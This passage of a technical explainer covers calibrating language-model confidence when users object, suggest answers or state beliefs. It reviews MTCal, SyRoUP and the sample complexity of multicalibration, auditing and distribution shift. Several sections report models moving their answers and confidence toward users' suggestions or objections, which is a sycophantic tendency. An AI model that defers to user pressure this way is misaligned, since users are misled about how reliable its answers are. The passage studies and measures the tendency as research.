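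Two of SyRoUP's developers later worked with Atwell and colleagues on a correction that needs fewer labels. It uses isotonic regression and known outcomes to correct the model's estimate before any new evidence appears, then shifts later estimates by the same amount in log-odds. This made the estimates more consistent with Bayes' rule. But the shift is the same whether or not the user has stated a belief, so it can't remove the effect of stating one. For GPT-4o-mini, the extra movement towards the user's belief was 0.075 in log-odds both before and after the correction.

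### Confidence under repeated objections

MTCal deals with users who object after the model answers. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three open models of 7B to 9B parameters on three sets of short-answer questions. After each answer, a simulated user sent one of eight objections at random. These ranged from "Are you certain about that?" to "That is a stupid response!", and one proposed a different answer. The conversation ended when the model changed its answer or after five turns.

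To follow calibration through a conversation, the researchers computed the expected calibration error (ECE) separately for each turn. They compared MTCal with five standard methods and with DCal, a version of MTCal trained on all turns together. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA:

| Method | ECE, first turn | ECE, second turn | ECE, all turns pooled | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
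| Answer probability | 6.43% | 26.41% | 9.36% | 0.222 |
| Platt scaling | 12.93% | 26.44% | 11.46% | 0.232 |
| Repeated sampling | 19.77% | 28.10% | 25.52% | 0.289 |
| Written confidence | 21.96% | 41.72% | 25.89% | 0.278 |
| P(True) | 22.87% | 32.47% | 23.29% | 0.255 |
| DCal | 6.60% | 21.29% | 8.36% | 0.226 |
| MTCal | 5.04% | 2.31% | 3.29% | 0.200 |

A single user objection roughly quadrupled the expected calibration error (ECE) of the answer probability, and the model became overconfident. MTCal almost eliminated the second-turn error and had the lowest second-turn ECE in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Its average was 4.5%, compared with 15.2% for DCal and 28.1% for the uncorrected answer probability.

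MTCal is a small neural network that reads the language model's internal states and outputs a confidence score. It can't be trained directly to reduce ECE, because sorting scores into bins makes ECE change in jumps, and neural networks learn through small, smooth adjustments. The researchers instead sorted the training answers from each turn into bins by answer probability and computed the share of correct answers in each bin. They then trained the network to output that share for every answer in the bin.

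Suppose 200 first-turn answers and 100 second-turn answers fall in the same bin, and 85% of the first-turn answers are correct but only 55% of the second-turn answers are. MTCal's targets are 0.85 for the first turn and 0.55 for the second. DCal pools the turns, so its target is 0.75 for all 300 answers, which is 10 points too low for the first turn and 20 points too high for the second. DCal can therefore have a pooled ECE of only 8.4% even though its second-turn ECE is 21.3%.

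Zhang and colleagues prove that a score calibrated at every turn is also calibrated overall, but as DCal shows, the reverse isn't true. Calibration at every turn is multicalibration with one group per turn. MTCal is designed to meet this stronger condition, whereas SyRoUP's formula guarantees only multiaccuracy. MTCal's groups are still simple, because no answer belongs to two turns.

### Would something simpler have worked?

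The large improvement may not require a neural network. MTCal's target depends only on the turn and the bin, so a developer could look up the shares in a table, which would be histogram binning done separately for each turn. SyRoUP's formula would also work if turns replaced kinds of suggestion. The comparison includes neither method, so although it shows that correcting each turn separately helps, it doesn't show whether reading the model's internal states helps further.

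The Platt scaling in the comparison also doesn't represent ordinary recalibration well. It was the only method that didn't use the conversation history, and on Llama's TriviaQA answers its first-turn expected calibration error (ECE) was about twice that of the uncorrected answer probability.

The researchers also tested a simpler remedy that requires no training. They scored each later answer as though it had directly followed the original question, with the rest of the conversation removed. For Llama on TriviaQA, this alone reduced the second-turn ECE of the answer probability from 26.4% to 8.1%. It helped less for Gemma 2 9B (15.5% to 10.3%) and Qwen2.5-7B (33.4% to 24.7%).

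Much of Llama's overconfidence therefore came from the conversation's effect on the score. This fits Tran's finding that token probabilities can rise just because a model is repeating something. MTCal still did better than the simple remedy for Llama and much better for Qwen, with second-turn errors of 2.3% and 3.1% respectively. For Gemma, it did not clearly beat the simple remedy until the third turn.

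The effect of pushback on the same confidence score varies between experiments. P(True)'s calibration stayed about the same when Tran challenged Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA with a wrong answer, but its ECE rose from 31% to 38% in the MTCal experiment with the same model and dataset. The two experiments used different objections and ways of marking answers, so a developer would need to measure the effect in their own product.

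MTCal has practical limits too. It needs access to a model's internal states, which companies such as OpenAI don't provide for their commercial models. It gives only one score for a whole reply, and the tests limited replies to a few words.

### What the turn number misses

Turn number doesn't capture what the user wrote. In Tran's experiments, all the follow-ups came on the second turn, but Qwen2.5-7B was right almost twice as often when the user simply asked again as when the user disputed the answer without suggesting a different one. A single confidence score for that turn could be calibrated on average but wrong for both kinds of message.

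MTCal's network might be able to use the model's internal states to distinguish polite messages, rude messages and messages that propose another answer. Its training doesn't reward this, because two second-turn answers with similar probabilities have the same target whichever kind of message the user sent.

The researchers chose each objection from a list, so they could check this without running new conversations. With 1,000 test questions per dataset, each of the eight objections would have about 125 second-turn answers. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error for one objection would be about 9 percentage points, so the check could detect a large gap but not a small one.

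Later turns also include only conversations in which the model had kept its answer until then, because a conversation ends when the answer changes. In one published example, the model answers "Henry IV" three times under pressure, and MTCal's confidence rises from 0.65 to 0.69 and then 0.75. When the model switches to a wrong answer, confidence falls to 0.44.

Lowering confidence when the model changes its answer is sensible if objections rarely contain the right answer. It could be badly wrong for users who correct the model, whose messages raised Qwen's accuracy in Tran's tests. A calibrator that had learned to do this would give many of the corrected answers too little confidence.

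### Simulated and real users

Simulated users let researchers ask the same question with different suggestions, so any difference in accuracy must come from the suggestion, not from the kind of person who makes it. Researchers also know the right answers, which are usually missing from records of real conversations.

But real users' objections are evidence about whether an answer is right, while MTCal's simulated users object to every answer. Suppose a model's first answers are right 60% of the time, and real users dispute 10% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Then only 27% of the disputed answers were right. A calibrator trained on indiscriminate objections would estimate 60%, so its confidence would probably be too high whenever the model stood by a disputed answer.

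The suggestions in the SyRoUP experiments have a similar problem. The wrong ones were random, whereas people's mistakes are often common misconceptions that a model may share. People are also more likely to be wrong on hard questions, where the model may also be unreliable. The simulation gives users the same chance of being right on every question, so it can't show how these shared weaknesses affect the model's confidence.

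Real people's certainty probably falls between the two extremes that Sicilia and colleagues tested. Few people are right exactly as often as they claim, but their certainty is usually some guide to their accuracy. Using their certainty may therefore help less than the results for perfectly reliable users suggest. People also rarely give a percentage, so software would have to recognise phrases such as "I'm fairly sure".

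Sicilia and colleagues say that observing real users would be better and suggest testing SyRoUP on such data. Research in this field often lacks human evidence. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner et al., 2025), a review of sycophancy research, found that current work doesn't evaluate how people perceive sycophancy.

### The experiment nobody has run

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that expert personas could inflate models' confidence, and called for calibration methods tailored to particular applications or user profiles, an idea similar to user-behaviour groups. Fedorova and colleagues ran the closest test of full multicalibration, using topic and reasoning groups, and their procedure would work for user behaviour with few changes.

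A direct test could start with a few thousand factual questions and several current models. After each model's first answer, the conversation would branch into different follow-ups. The user might ask again, agree, dispute the answer, suggest a right or wrong alternative, or do two of these at once. Varying the user's certainty and language within each branch would make the groups overlap. All the branches from one question would have to stay together in either the calibration set or the test set, because otherwise a method could do well by memorising which questions are hard.

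The groups would include all users, users who suggest an answer, users who dispute one, users who do both, and cases where the model adopts a suggestion. Errors in detecting these groups would count as part of the result. The test would ideally use more than one raw score, including P(True) and the answer probability with the conversation removed, because pushback affects them differently.

Multicalibration should then be compared with simpler methods that use the same labels. These include a single isotonic regression for all users, a lookup table for each turn, SyRoUP's separate curves and a logistic regression with one adjustment per behaviour. Groups based on the model's reasoning are another alternative, though perhaps a weak one here. Sicilia and colleagues had people read a sample of Qwen2's explanations, half of them written after a wrong suggestion, and only 1.5% of the explanations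 mentioned that a user had suggested an answer.

The main result would be the gap between confidence and accuracy for each behaviour at each confidence level, measured on new questions. The researchers should also check combinations that weren't on the list of groups, where opposite errors could still cancel out. They could then repeat the measurements on a smaller sample of real conversations, with people marking the answers, to see whether the corrections still work when users choose what to dispute.

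If isotonic regression leaves only small gaps, user-behaviour groups aren't worth adding. If one adjustment per behaviour closes the remaining gaps, multiaccuracy is enough. Full multicalibration would be justified if that regression left large errors at particular confidence levels and the patching algorithm or MCGrad removed them.

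## How much labelled data does the guarantee need?

Someone has to check every answer in a calibration set, so labelling is often the most expensive part of correcting a model's confidence. Sample complexity is the number of labelled examples needed to bring an error below a chosen level with a chosen probability. In 2026, theorists first worked out how this number grows for multicalibration as the chosen error level gets smaller.

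Their results measure a group's error with absolute gaps instead of squared ones:

error(g) = Σₚ P(f(X) = p and X is in g) · |gap(p, g)|.

Each group's error is its expected calibration error (ECE) multiplied by its share of all interactions. The multicalibration error, ε, is the largest of these products. For the group "everyone", the product equals the ECE because the group's share is 1.

### From 1/ε² to 1/ε³

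Collina and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, proved that about 1/ε³ labelled examples are necessary and sufficient for a multicalibration error of ε. Ordinary calibration needs only about 1/ε². Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The multicalibration result allows the number of groups to grow as any fixed power of 1/ε, and it assumes that the examples are a random sample of the interactions the system will score.

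Ordinary calibration needs few labels because a constant confidence score equal to the model's overall accuracy satisfies it. Estimating that accuracy to within ε takes about 1/ε² labels, as in an opinion poll.

A rough calculation shows where the extra factor of 1/ε comes from. Suppose a system uses K evenly spaced scores. Rounding to the nearest one causes an error of about 1/K. If n labelled answers are spread evenly across the scores, each score gets about n/K of them, so the estimated accuracy of the answers with that score is off by about √(K/n). Using more scores reduces the rounding error but makes each estimate noisier. Both errors are about ε when K = 1/ε and n = 1/ε³.

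The algorithm that achieves this rate goes through the labelled examples one at a time, scoring each before seeing whether the answer was correct. It chooses the score to counteract the errors built up so far in each group and at each score. Every example therefore produces a slightly different scoring rule. To score a new interaction, the system picks one of these rules at random.

The guarantee for the original 2017 algorithm required about 1/ε⁷ examples by the same measure, and randomised methods later reduced this to 1/ε⁴. At ε = 0.1, these rates are ten million and 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the newer 1/ε³ rate. All three are worst-case upper limits, so an older algorithm may need far fewer examples on ordinary data.

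### Recovering a staircase

To prove that fewer labels can't be enough, Collina and colleagues constructed a deliberately hard case with m equally common kinds of interaction, where m is slightly less than 1/ε. Accuracy rises from one kind to the next, but a hidden choice for each kind shifts its accuracy by roughly 1/m. The learner knows the general pattern and has to find out the hidden choices from labelled examples.

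Without groups, the predictor could give everyone the average, regardless of their place on the staircase. The proof adds groups whose number grows only as a power of log(1/ε). Combinations of these groups can approximate any division of the staircase into a lower and an upper part.

Accuracy only rises from one kind of interaction to the next, so any score the system uses is too high for the kinds below some step and too low for those above it. These errors can cancel out when averaged over all interactions, but comparing the kinds below the step with those above it reveals them. The system must therefore score nearly every kind close to its true accuracy to keep its multicalibration error small.

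This is possible only if the learner has recovered the hidden choices. Detecting a shift of 1/m takes about m² labels at each of the m steps, so the total is about m³, or 1/ε³, ignoring logarithms. In the formal version, the number of possible staircases is exponential in m, and each labelled example provides only about 1/m² units of information for telling them apart.

A smooth rise in accuracy is common enough, but the groups in this proof come from coding theory and don't resemble behaviours such as "the user disputes the last reply". The result shows that no better guarantee can hold for every possible set of groups, but a particular list of behaviours may need fewer than 1/ε³ labels.

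### A short list of behaviours

A simpler method works when the number of groups, k, is fixed. It sorts interactions into cells according to exactly which groups they belong to. There are at most 2ᵏ cells, so four behaviours give up to 16. The system estimates the average accuracy in each cell and uses that estimate as the score for every interaction in it. Every group is made up of whole cells, so accurate cell scores also make the groups calibrated.

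This takes about 2ᵏ/ε² labels. For a fixed list, 2ᵏ is a constant, so the number of labels grows at the same rate as for ordinary calibration as ε shrinks. The constant can be very large, however:

| Target error ε | Ordinary calibration (1/ε²) | Multicalibration (1/ε³) | Cells for 4 behaviours (16/ε²) | Cells for 10 behaviours (1,024/ε²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 102,400 |
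| 0.05 | 400 | 8,000 | 6,400 | 409,600 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 160,000 | 10,240,000 |

These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the requirement grows but not how many labels to collect. Halving the error takes four times as many labels at a rate of 1/ε² and eight times as many at 1/ε³.

For cells, the constant is easy to restore. At 80% accuracy, an estimate from 64 labels is typically off by five points, so 16 equally common cells would need about 1,000 labels instead of 6,400, and 1,024 cells would need about 65,500. Many cells may also be empty because, for example, a user can't dispute a reply on the first turn. If only 50 of the 1,024 patterns occurred, all equally often, about 3,200 labels would be enough.

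The cell method doesn't use the model's original confidence score, so all answers in a cell get the same confidence. Sorting the original scores into five bins within each cell would preserve some of their information but require about five times as many labels.

### Rare behaviours

Meeting a target of ε = 0.01 takes about a million labels at the general rate, but it guarantees nothing about a group that makes up 1% of traffic. The group's error is its share, 0.01, multiplied by its average gap, which can't exceed 1, so the error can't exceed 0.01. A system could show these users 100% confidence every time, be wrong every time, and still meet the target.

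Guaranteeing an average gap of at most five points for this group would require ε = 0.0005. At the general rate, that would take eight billion labels.

Estimating one group's accuracy directly is much cheaper. With m labelled answers from the group and a true accuracy of u, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 · √(u(1 − u)/m). This is widest at u = 0.5, where a margin of five points requires 384 labels, or about 400. (The figure of 64 above was for a typical error of five points at 80% accuracy. This one is for an error that rarely exceeds five points at any accuracy.)

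Collecting 400 cases from a group that makes up 1% of traffic would take about 40,000 labels if the traffic were sampled at random. If the group's answers were spread evenly over ten confidence levels, achieving the same margin at every level would take 4,000 labels from the group, or about 400,000 from random traffic. That is still far below the eight billion given by the general rate, because the general rate has to cover any set of groups and apply the same tiny tolerance to all of them.

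If errors aren't weighted by group size, a group too rare to appear in any realistic sample could determine the whole error, as Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*. Bairaktari (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under $\ell_p$ Error*, raises a similar problem with judging a system by the confidence level where its error is largest, however rarely it uses that level.

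As a compromise, Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, set each group's tolerance to ε multiplied by the square root of its share of the data. With ε = 0.01, a 1% group whose answers all have the same score can then have a gap of ten points, whereas a fixed tolerance of ε would allow 100. The square root matches how sampling error behaves, since a group with a hundredth of the labels has estimates ten times as noisy. In the worst case, their method needs about 1/ε⁴ examples, which is 100 million for ε = 0.01.

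### Labelling rare behaviours on purpose

A developer can avoid most of this cost by using software to search 40,000 logged interactions for disputes, then paying to label only the 400 or so that it finds. Including rare cases in a sample at a higher rate than they occur is called oversampling.

Suppose disputes make up 1% of traffic, and the model's next answer is right 50% of the time after a dispute and 85% of the time otherwise. A random sample of 4,000 interactions would include about 40 disputes, so the estimate of accuracy after a dispute would typically be off by 8 points. With 2,000 disputes and 2,000 other interactions, that typical error would fall to 1.1 points. The typical error in the estimate of overall accuracy would rise slightly, from 0.6 to 0.8 points.

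The oversampled data no longer resemble real traffic. Accuracy is 67.5% in the sample but 84.7% in traffic. If the correction algorithm used the sample figure to adjust a score that both kinds of interaction share, the adjusted score would be 17 points too low on average.

Reweighting solves this. Each example gets a weight equal to its group's share of traffic divided by its group's share of the sample, which is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for disputes and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for everything else. The weighted accuracy is then 84.7%, the correct figure for real traffic. The algorithm has to use the same weights when it measures how common a slice is, and so does the developer when checking the Brier score on validation data.

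But reweighting also returns disputes to 1% of the total, so a tolerance based on group size will again allow large errors on them. A developer who has paid for 2,000 labelled disputes should set a separate limit on that group's average gap. Haghtalab and colleagues study a guarantee that limits each group's error separately, regardless of the group's size. The number of examples their method needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of groups, whereas with size-weighted errors it grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

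Disputes for labelling should be chosen at random from those the detector flags, because the most blatant ones may differ from the rest. Even oversampling may not find enough examples of very rare combinations. If one interaction in 10,000 is a dispute in French that also suggests an answer, finding 400 examples means searching about four million logs. Adding simulated objections to questions with known answers would take less work, but the correction would then depend on how closely they resembled real users' objections.

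One labelled interaction can count towards several groups, so overlapping groups need fewer labels in total. For example, a dispute in French counts towards disputes, French, and disputes in French. Ten behaviours with five confidence levels each make 50 slices. At 400 labels per slice, they would need 20,000 labels if the groups didn't overlap.

### A fixed score for each interaction

The algorithm behind the 1/ε³ rate chooses a scoring rule at random each time. Two users could therefore send the same message, get the same answer and see different confidence scores, which would make the scores harder to trust. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, note that the randomness also makes a system harder to audit and its results harder to reproduce.

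Removing the randomness from a system's confidence scores can break calibration. In their example, adapted here to a chatbot, users ask two questions equally often, and the model always gets question A wrong and question B right. The system gives A a score of 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for B. A third of the answers scored 1/3 are then right, as are two-thirds of those scored 2/3, so the system is perfectly calibrated. But if the developer fixes each question's score at either 1/3 or 2/3, the ECE is always at least 1/6.

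This happens only when particular inputs make up a large share of traffic. If every input is rare, the system can make one random choice for each in advance, and the resulting errors average out. To handle common inputs, Noarov and Roth first estimate a range for the accuracy on each input. The range is narrow for inputs that appear often in the data and runs from 0 to 1 for those that appear rarely or never. The algorithm keeps its scores close to these ranges, which leaves little randomness to remove for common inputs.

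The result is a fixed score for each input, with no loss in the rate. The number of examples required is about

(1/ε + log |G|) / ε²,

where |G| is the number of groups. The best earlier guarantee for fixed scores was about 1/ε⁶, or a million examples at ε = 0.1 instead of 1,000.

The formula also shows that adding groups to the list requires little extra data when errors are weighted by size. At ε = 0.05, it gives about 8,900 examples for ten groups and 10,800 for a thousand. But halving ε would raise the requirement for ten groups to about 68,000, more than seven times as many.

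### Groups too numerous to list

An algorithm can check ten or a thousand groups one by one. It can't do this if the groups are, say, everything that a small decision tree could pick out from a user's message and history. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, asks how many labels a learner needs when it can only search such a family indirectly. The learner sends weighted examples to a search routine, which returns the group that fits them best. (ERM stands for empirical risk minimisation, the usual name for this kind of fitting.)

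The number of labelled examples needed depends on the family's VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of interactions that its groups can divide up in every possible way. A list of 1,000 groups has a VC dimension of at most 9, but a family of trees can have a much larger one. Okoroafor's algorithm needs about d/ε³ examples, while a learner that can go through the whole family needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε². At ε = 0.05 and d = 20, Okoroafor's algorithm needs about 160,000 examples and the other learner about 16,000. Earlier algorithms that relied on a search routine needed at least 1/ε⁷.

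Okoroafor also proves that the extra labels are unavoidable for families with d above roughly 1/ε, if the learner can make only a reasonable number of searches. The proof uses a family with a few revealing groups and a huge number of random decoys. In every search, some decoy fits at least as well as the revealing groups, so the routine never returns a revealing group. The learner then has to estimate about d/ε separate accuracies from labels alone, which takes about 1/ε² labels each.

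None of this is a problem for a developer with a written list of behaviours. It matters more for methods that discover groups automatically, as MCGrad does with its trees, although Okoroafor's rates are for an algorithm other than MCGrad.

### A cheaper guarantee

Calibrated multiaccuracy is weaker than multicalibration but stronger than either of its parts. It requires confidence to equal accuracy at every level among all users, and average confidence to equal average accuracy within each group. The table shows what it can miss, using four equally common kinds of interaction:

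| | Confidence | Accuracy after a dispute | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Lower score | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Answers scored 0.90 are right 90% of the time, and answers scored 0.60 are right 60% of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.75, whether or not the answer follows a dispute. The scores therefore satisfy calibrated multiaccuracy, yet within each of these two groups every score is off by ten percentage points, which multicalibration would rule out.

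Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, showed that this guarantee needs less data than multicalibration. With randomised scores, and a number of groups that grows as a power of 1/ε, the number of examples needed grows as about 1/ε^(5/2). With fixed scores it grows as about 1/ε^(8/3), multiplied by the cube root of log |G|. Ignoring that factor and constants, ε = 0.05 takes about 1,800 examples with randomised scores and 2,900 with fixed ones, compared with 8,000 for multicalibration. At ε = 0.01 the figures, in the same order, are 100,000, 215,000 and a million.

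The saving comes from how the randomised algorithm rounds its scores. It moves each score at random to one of the two nearest levels, with probabilities that leave the average in every group unchanged. It also spaces the levels so that the calibration errors from neighbouring intervals nearly cancel. This makes the rounding error with K levels about 1/K² instead of 1/K. Balancing this against the sampling error of √(K/n) gives n = 1/ε^(5/2).

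This trick can't be applied directly to fixed scores, and Lu, Noarov and Roth's method for them may take exponential time. For a small set of behaviours, it is more practical to fit a regression with one adjustment per group, apply ordinary recalibration, and then check that the recalibration hasn't undone the first step.

Predicting several related quantities for each answer takes more labelled data. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, studied systems that predict k quantities together, such as the mean and spread of an outcome. For two or more quantities, the number of examples needed scales as about 1/ε^(k+2). If a system predicted both the mark an essay would receive and how much that mark might vary, ε = 0.05 would correspond to 160,000 examples. An answer that is simply right or wrong doesn't need this extra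 data, because the probability of being right also determines the spread.

### Checking someone else's scores

A customer or regulator may want to check a system's confidence scores without being able to retrain it. The calculation is simple when there are only a few groups. They label a fresh sample, sort it by group and confidence level, and compare confidence with accuracy in each slice. But even a perfectly calibrated system will appear to fail, because accuracy in a finite sample differs from confidence by chance.

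Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *ProbabilityBench*, using simulated cases whose true probabilities they could calculate exactly. One simulation is about whether a journal or conference will accept a paper, given a description of its strengths and weaknesses, and another is about whether a company will default on its debts. They used ten score bins to estimate multicalibration error for 53 groups in the first simulation and 45 in the second, plus the full population in each.

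Even the true probabilities, whose real error is zero, had a positive estimated error at every sample size. The estimates shrank as the samples grew, and they could still be used to distinguish good predictors from bad ones. For example, a constant prediction equal to the overall rate had a substantially larger error than a logistic regression trained on 1,000 examples.

The error is positive because chance makes accuracy in any sample slightly too high or too low, and taking absolute values stops these deviations from cancelling out. Taking the maximum then selects the group with the largest deviation. Suppose an auditor checks 50 groups of 100 answers, and every answer has a score of 0.8 and an 80% chance of being right. The gap in a single group is typically about 4 points, but the largest of the 50 is typically about 10, so an auditor who reported only the worst group would report a 10-point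 error in a perfectly calibrated system.

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, reduce this problem by dividing each group's error by the amount of noise expected in a group of that size. They also avoid bins by sorting a group's answers by confidence, adding up the differences between outcome and confidence, and finding the range of confidence over which the total is furthest from zero. On two public datasets, the measure became noisy when they left out the adjustment for group size. They suggest ignoring groups with fewer than about ten members.

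The adjustment gives small groups less weight. In a random sample of 10,000 answers with similar scores, a 20-point error in a group of 100 counts the same as a 2-point error overall. An auditor who cares about disputes should therefore oversample them, as a developer would, to distinguish their error from noise. The formula that Guy and colleagues use allows examples to be weighted, so the auditor can oversample disputes without distorting the overall result.

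An auditor can also use simulation to check whether the measured error is larger than chance alone would produce. The auditor keeps the system's scores but replaces the real outcomes with random ones, marking an answer scored 0.8 as correct with probability 0.8. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large the measured error would be if the scores were perfectly calibrated. A real error larger than 95% of the simulated ones is evidence of miscalibration. If the real error is smaller than that, the sample may have been too small to reveal miscalibration, so an audit should also report the margin of error for each group.

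Some natural measures of multicalibration error can't be estimated from any finite sample. One is the smallest average change to the scores that would make them perfectly multicalibrated. Derhake and colleagues found a case in which this distance is zero, but jumps to at least 0.3 if one of the true probabilities changes by any amount. No finite number of labels can rule out an arbitrarily small change, so Derhake and colleagues propose a smoothed version of the distance that an auditor can estimate.

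Large families of groups also cause a computational problem. Okoroafor shows that estimating a system's multicalibration error doesn't take an excessive number of labels, about (d + m)/ε² for a system that uses m different scores. Finding the worst group is the hard part. A group may be overconfident at some scores and underconfident at others, so a complete search has to consider all 2ᵐ combinations of directions, which means about a million separate searches for 20 scores.

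There is probably no fast general method for estimating the error closely. Okoroafor proves that approximating it to within a small constant factor is NP-hard for some families of groups, so a fast method that worked for every family would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. This holds even for some families in which it is easy to find the best-fitting group for a given set of weighted examples. For such a family, producing multicalibrated scores can be easier than checking how well calibrated someone else's are. A rougher estimate is still feasible. If there are m scores, fewer than 4m searches can estimate the error to within a factor of √m, which is about 4.5 for 20 scores. An auditor who names ten behaviours in advance can calculate the error for each one directly, without searching.

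## What happens to the guarantee when user behaviour changes?

A developer fits a correction to past conversations and applies it to future ones, so the guarantee depends on what changed in between. Covariate shift changes the mix of inputs but not the chance of a correct answer to each input, while concept shift changes that chance.

Here, an input is the whole conversation up to the answer. If the model and the facts are fixed, the chance that the model answers a given conversation correctly is fixed too. A new population of users can only change how common each conversation is, which is a covariate shift. But a correction uses only a few features of each conversation, such as whether the user suggests an answer. Accuracy within a group of conversations that share these features can change when the mix of conversations in the group changes, and this looks like concept shift to the developer.

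### More users suggest an answer

In the earlier example, half of all users suggest an answer, and the model is 70% accurate for them and 90% accurate for everyone else. The share who suggest an answer could rise to 90%, for example if the product moved from a search page to a homework app.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who suggest an answer | 50% | 90% |
| Overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.72 |
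| Single score for everyone | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average of the group scores (0.70 and 0.90) | 0.80 | 0.72 |

A single score of 0.80 was calibrated before the change but is 8 points too high after it. The group scores are still right for both kinds of user, without any newly labelled answers. Their average falls to 0.72, which is the new accuracy, so the developer can calculate it from unlabelled traffic.

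### Different users in the same group

The accuracy of 0.70 is itself an average. Suppose half of the suggestions are right, and the model's accuracy is 0.95 after a right suggestion and 0.45 after a wrong one. If only 20% of suggestions are right in the new population, accuracy in the group falls to

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.55,

while the group's score is still 0.70. The model treats each conversation exactly as before, but the score is now 15 points too high. A swing of this size is plausible, since accuracy after a suggestion ranged from 43% to 84% in the SyRoUP experiments as the share of right suggestions went from none to all.

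Splitting the group by whether the model adopted the suggestion can make this overconfidence worse. This example assumes that every wrong answer after a wrong suggestion repeats the suggestion. In the original population, the model adopts 75% of suggestions, and its answer is right 63% of the time when it does and 90% of the time when it doesn't. Separate scores of 0.63 and 0.90 are more informative than 0.70 for both. After the change, adopted answers are right only 30% of the time, so their score is 0.33 too high. The group's average score rises to 0.73, which is further from its accuracy of 0.55 than the single score of 0.70 was.

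The adoption rate is more useful as a warning that users' suggestions have become more or less accurate. The model adopts 95% of right suggestions and 55% of wrong ones, so if a share r of suggestions is right, the adoption rate is 0.55 + 0.40r. A fall in the adoption rate from 75% to 63% therefore implies that r has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, and the developer can detect this without labelling new data. The estimate fails if the model's tendency to adopt right or wrong suggestions has also changed.

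### Universal adaptability

*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) identifies the population shifts under which a correction remains valid. It starts from a problem in survey research: estimating the average outcome in one population from outcomes recorded in another. The standard solution, propensity scoring, estimates how much more common each kind of person is in the new population and weights the old records accordingly, so every new population needs its own weights. Kim and colleagues instead fit one set of predictions to the old population and average them over each new one.

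In terms of confidence scores, let w(X) be the number of times more common an input X is in new traffic than in the calibration data. Under covariate shift,

new accuracy − new average confidence = E[w(X) · (Y − f(X))],

where E is an average over the old population. The right side is the error of the old scores in a weighted group. Suppose the correction has already made this error at most α for every weighting c in some class. Kim and colleagues then prove that, for any new population,

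error of the average score ≤ error of propensity scoring + α + Δ,

where Δ is the average difference between c and the true weights w, and c is the weighting that propensity scoring uses. Since no score can be off by more than 1, the error is also at most α + Δ. Predictions with this property are called universally adaptable, because one set of them does about as well as weights made to measure for each population.

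When the share of suggestions rises from 50% to 90%, w is 1.8 for users who suggest an answer and 0.2 for the rest. A correction that lists both groups can reproduce this weighting exactly, so Δ is zero. When suggestions become less reliable, w is 0.4 for right suggestions and 1.6 for wrong ones, and no combination of the listed groups can reproduce it. The closest weighting is 1 for everyone in the group, which gives Δ = 0.6. The bound then allows an error of 60 points in this group, but the actual error is 15. A weighting outside the class does harm only to the extent that it favours inputs whose scores are wrong in the same direction.

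The theorem needs only multiaccuracy because it concerns averages, but keeping the scores calibrated within groups after a shift requires more. Ye and Li prove that multicalibration carries over if the original correction covered every product of a weighting and a group. With yes-or-no groups, these products are overlaps.

The earlier example of a constant score of 0.80 shows why the overlaps matter. Accuracy was 0.90 for interactions that were both a suggestion and a follow-up turn, or neither, and 0.70 for the rest. If suggestions rise from 50% to 90% of messages on both first and follow-up turns, overall accuracy is still 0.80, as the theorem guarantees. But accuracy becomes 0.88 on follow-up turns and 0.72 on first turns, so the score is off by 8 points on both.

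The guarantee is also weaker for rare groups. If 1% of users dispute the last reply and the model's confidence scores for them are 10 points too high, this adds only 0.1 points to the overall error, which a tolerance weighted by group size will allow. If disputes grow to 20% of traffic, the same gap adds 2 points. If a group with share s becomes all of the traffic, Ye and Li's bound on the error is α/s, where α is the original tolerance. For a 1% group, that is 100 times the original tolerance. A developer who expects a behaviour to spread should therefore oversample it in the calibration set beforehand.

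### Tests on surveys

Kim and colleagues tested the idea by predicting whether people would die within 15 years. They fitted predictions to one US health survey of about 20,000 adults and applied them to another. Mortality was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second, largely because the surveys sampled different kinds of people. The table gives the absolute errors in percentage points.

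| Method | Everyone | Hispanic | Aged 70–74 | Aged 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average from the first survey | 10.1 | 8.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Propensity scoring | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Random forest | 1.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Random forest, multicalibrated | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

The ordinary random forest had already removed most of the error, because it used age, health and the other features that differed between the surveys. Multicalibration halved the remaining overall error and improved predictions for most groups, but made them worse for the oldest group. A forest refitted with weights for the second survey did slightly better overall, with an error of 0.35 points.

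The choice of weightings mattered more in a harsher test, where the task was to predict whether people had voted. Kim and colleagues took a real difference between two sets of interviews and exaggerated it in steps. A correction that used linear regression to search for errors kept its error low. A correction that used decision trees did well when the shift was generated by a tree, but had considerable errors when it was generated by a logistic formula.

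Ye and Li found the opposite in their simulations, where trees worked much better than linear corrections under irregular, nonlinear shifts. They advise developers who know the likely shifts to build them into the correction, and those who don't to use trees. The voting results make trees look less safe as a default. For a chatbot, the most likely shifts are changes in how often users suggest, dispute or ask again, and a plain list of groups covers those without a search.

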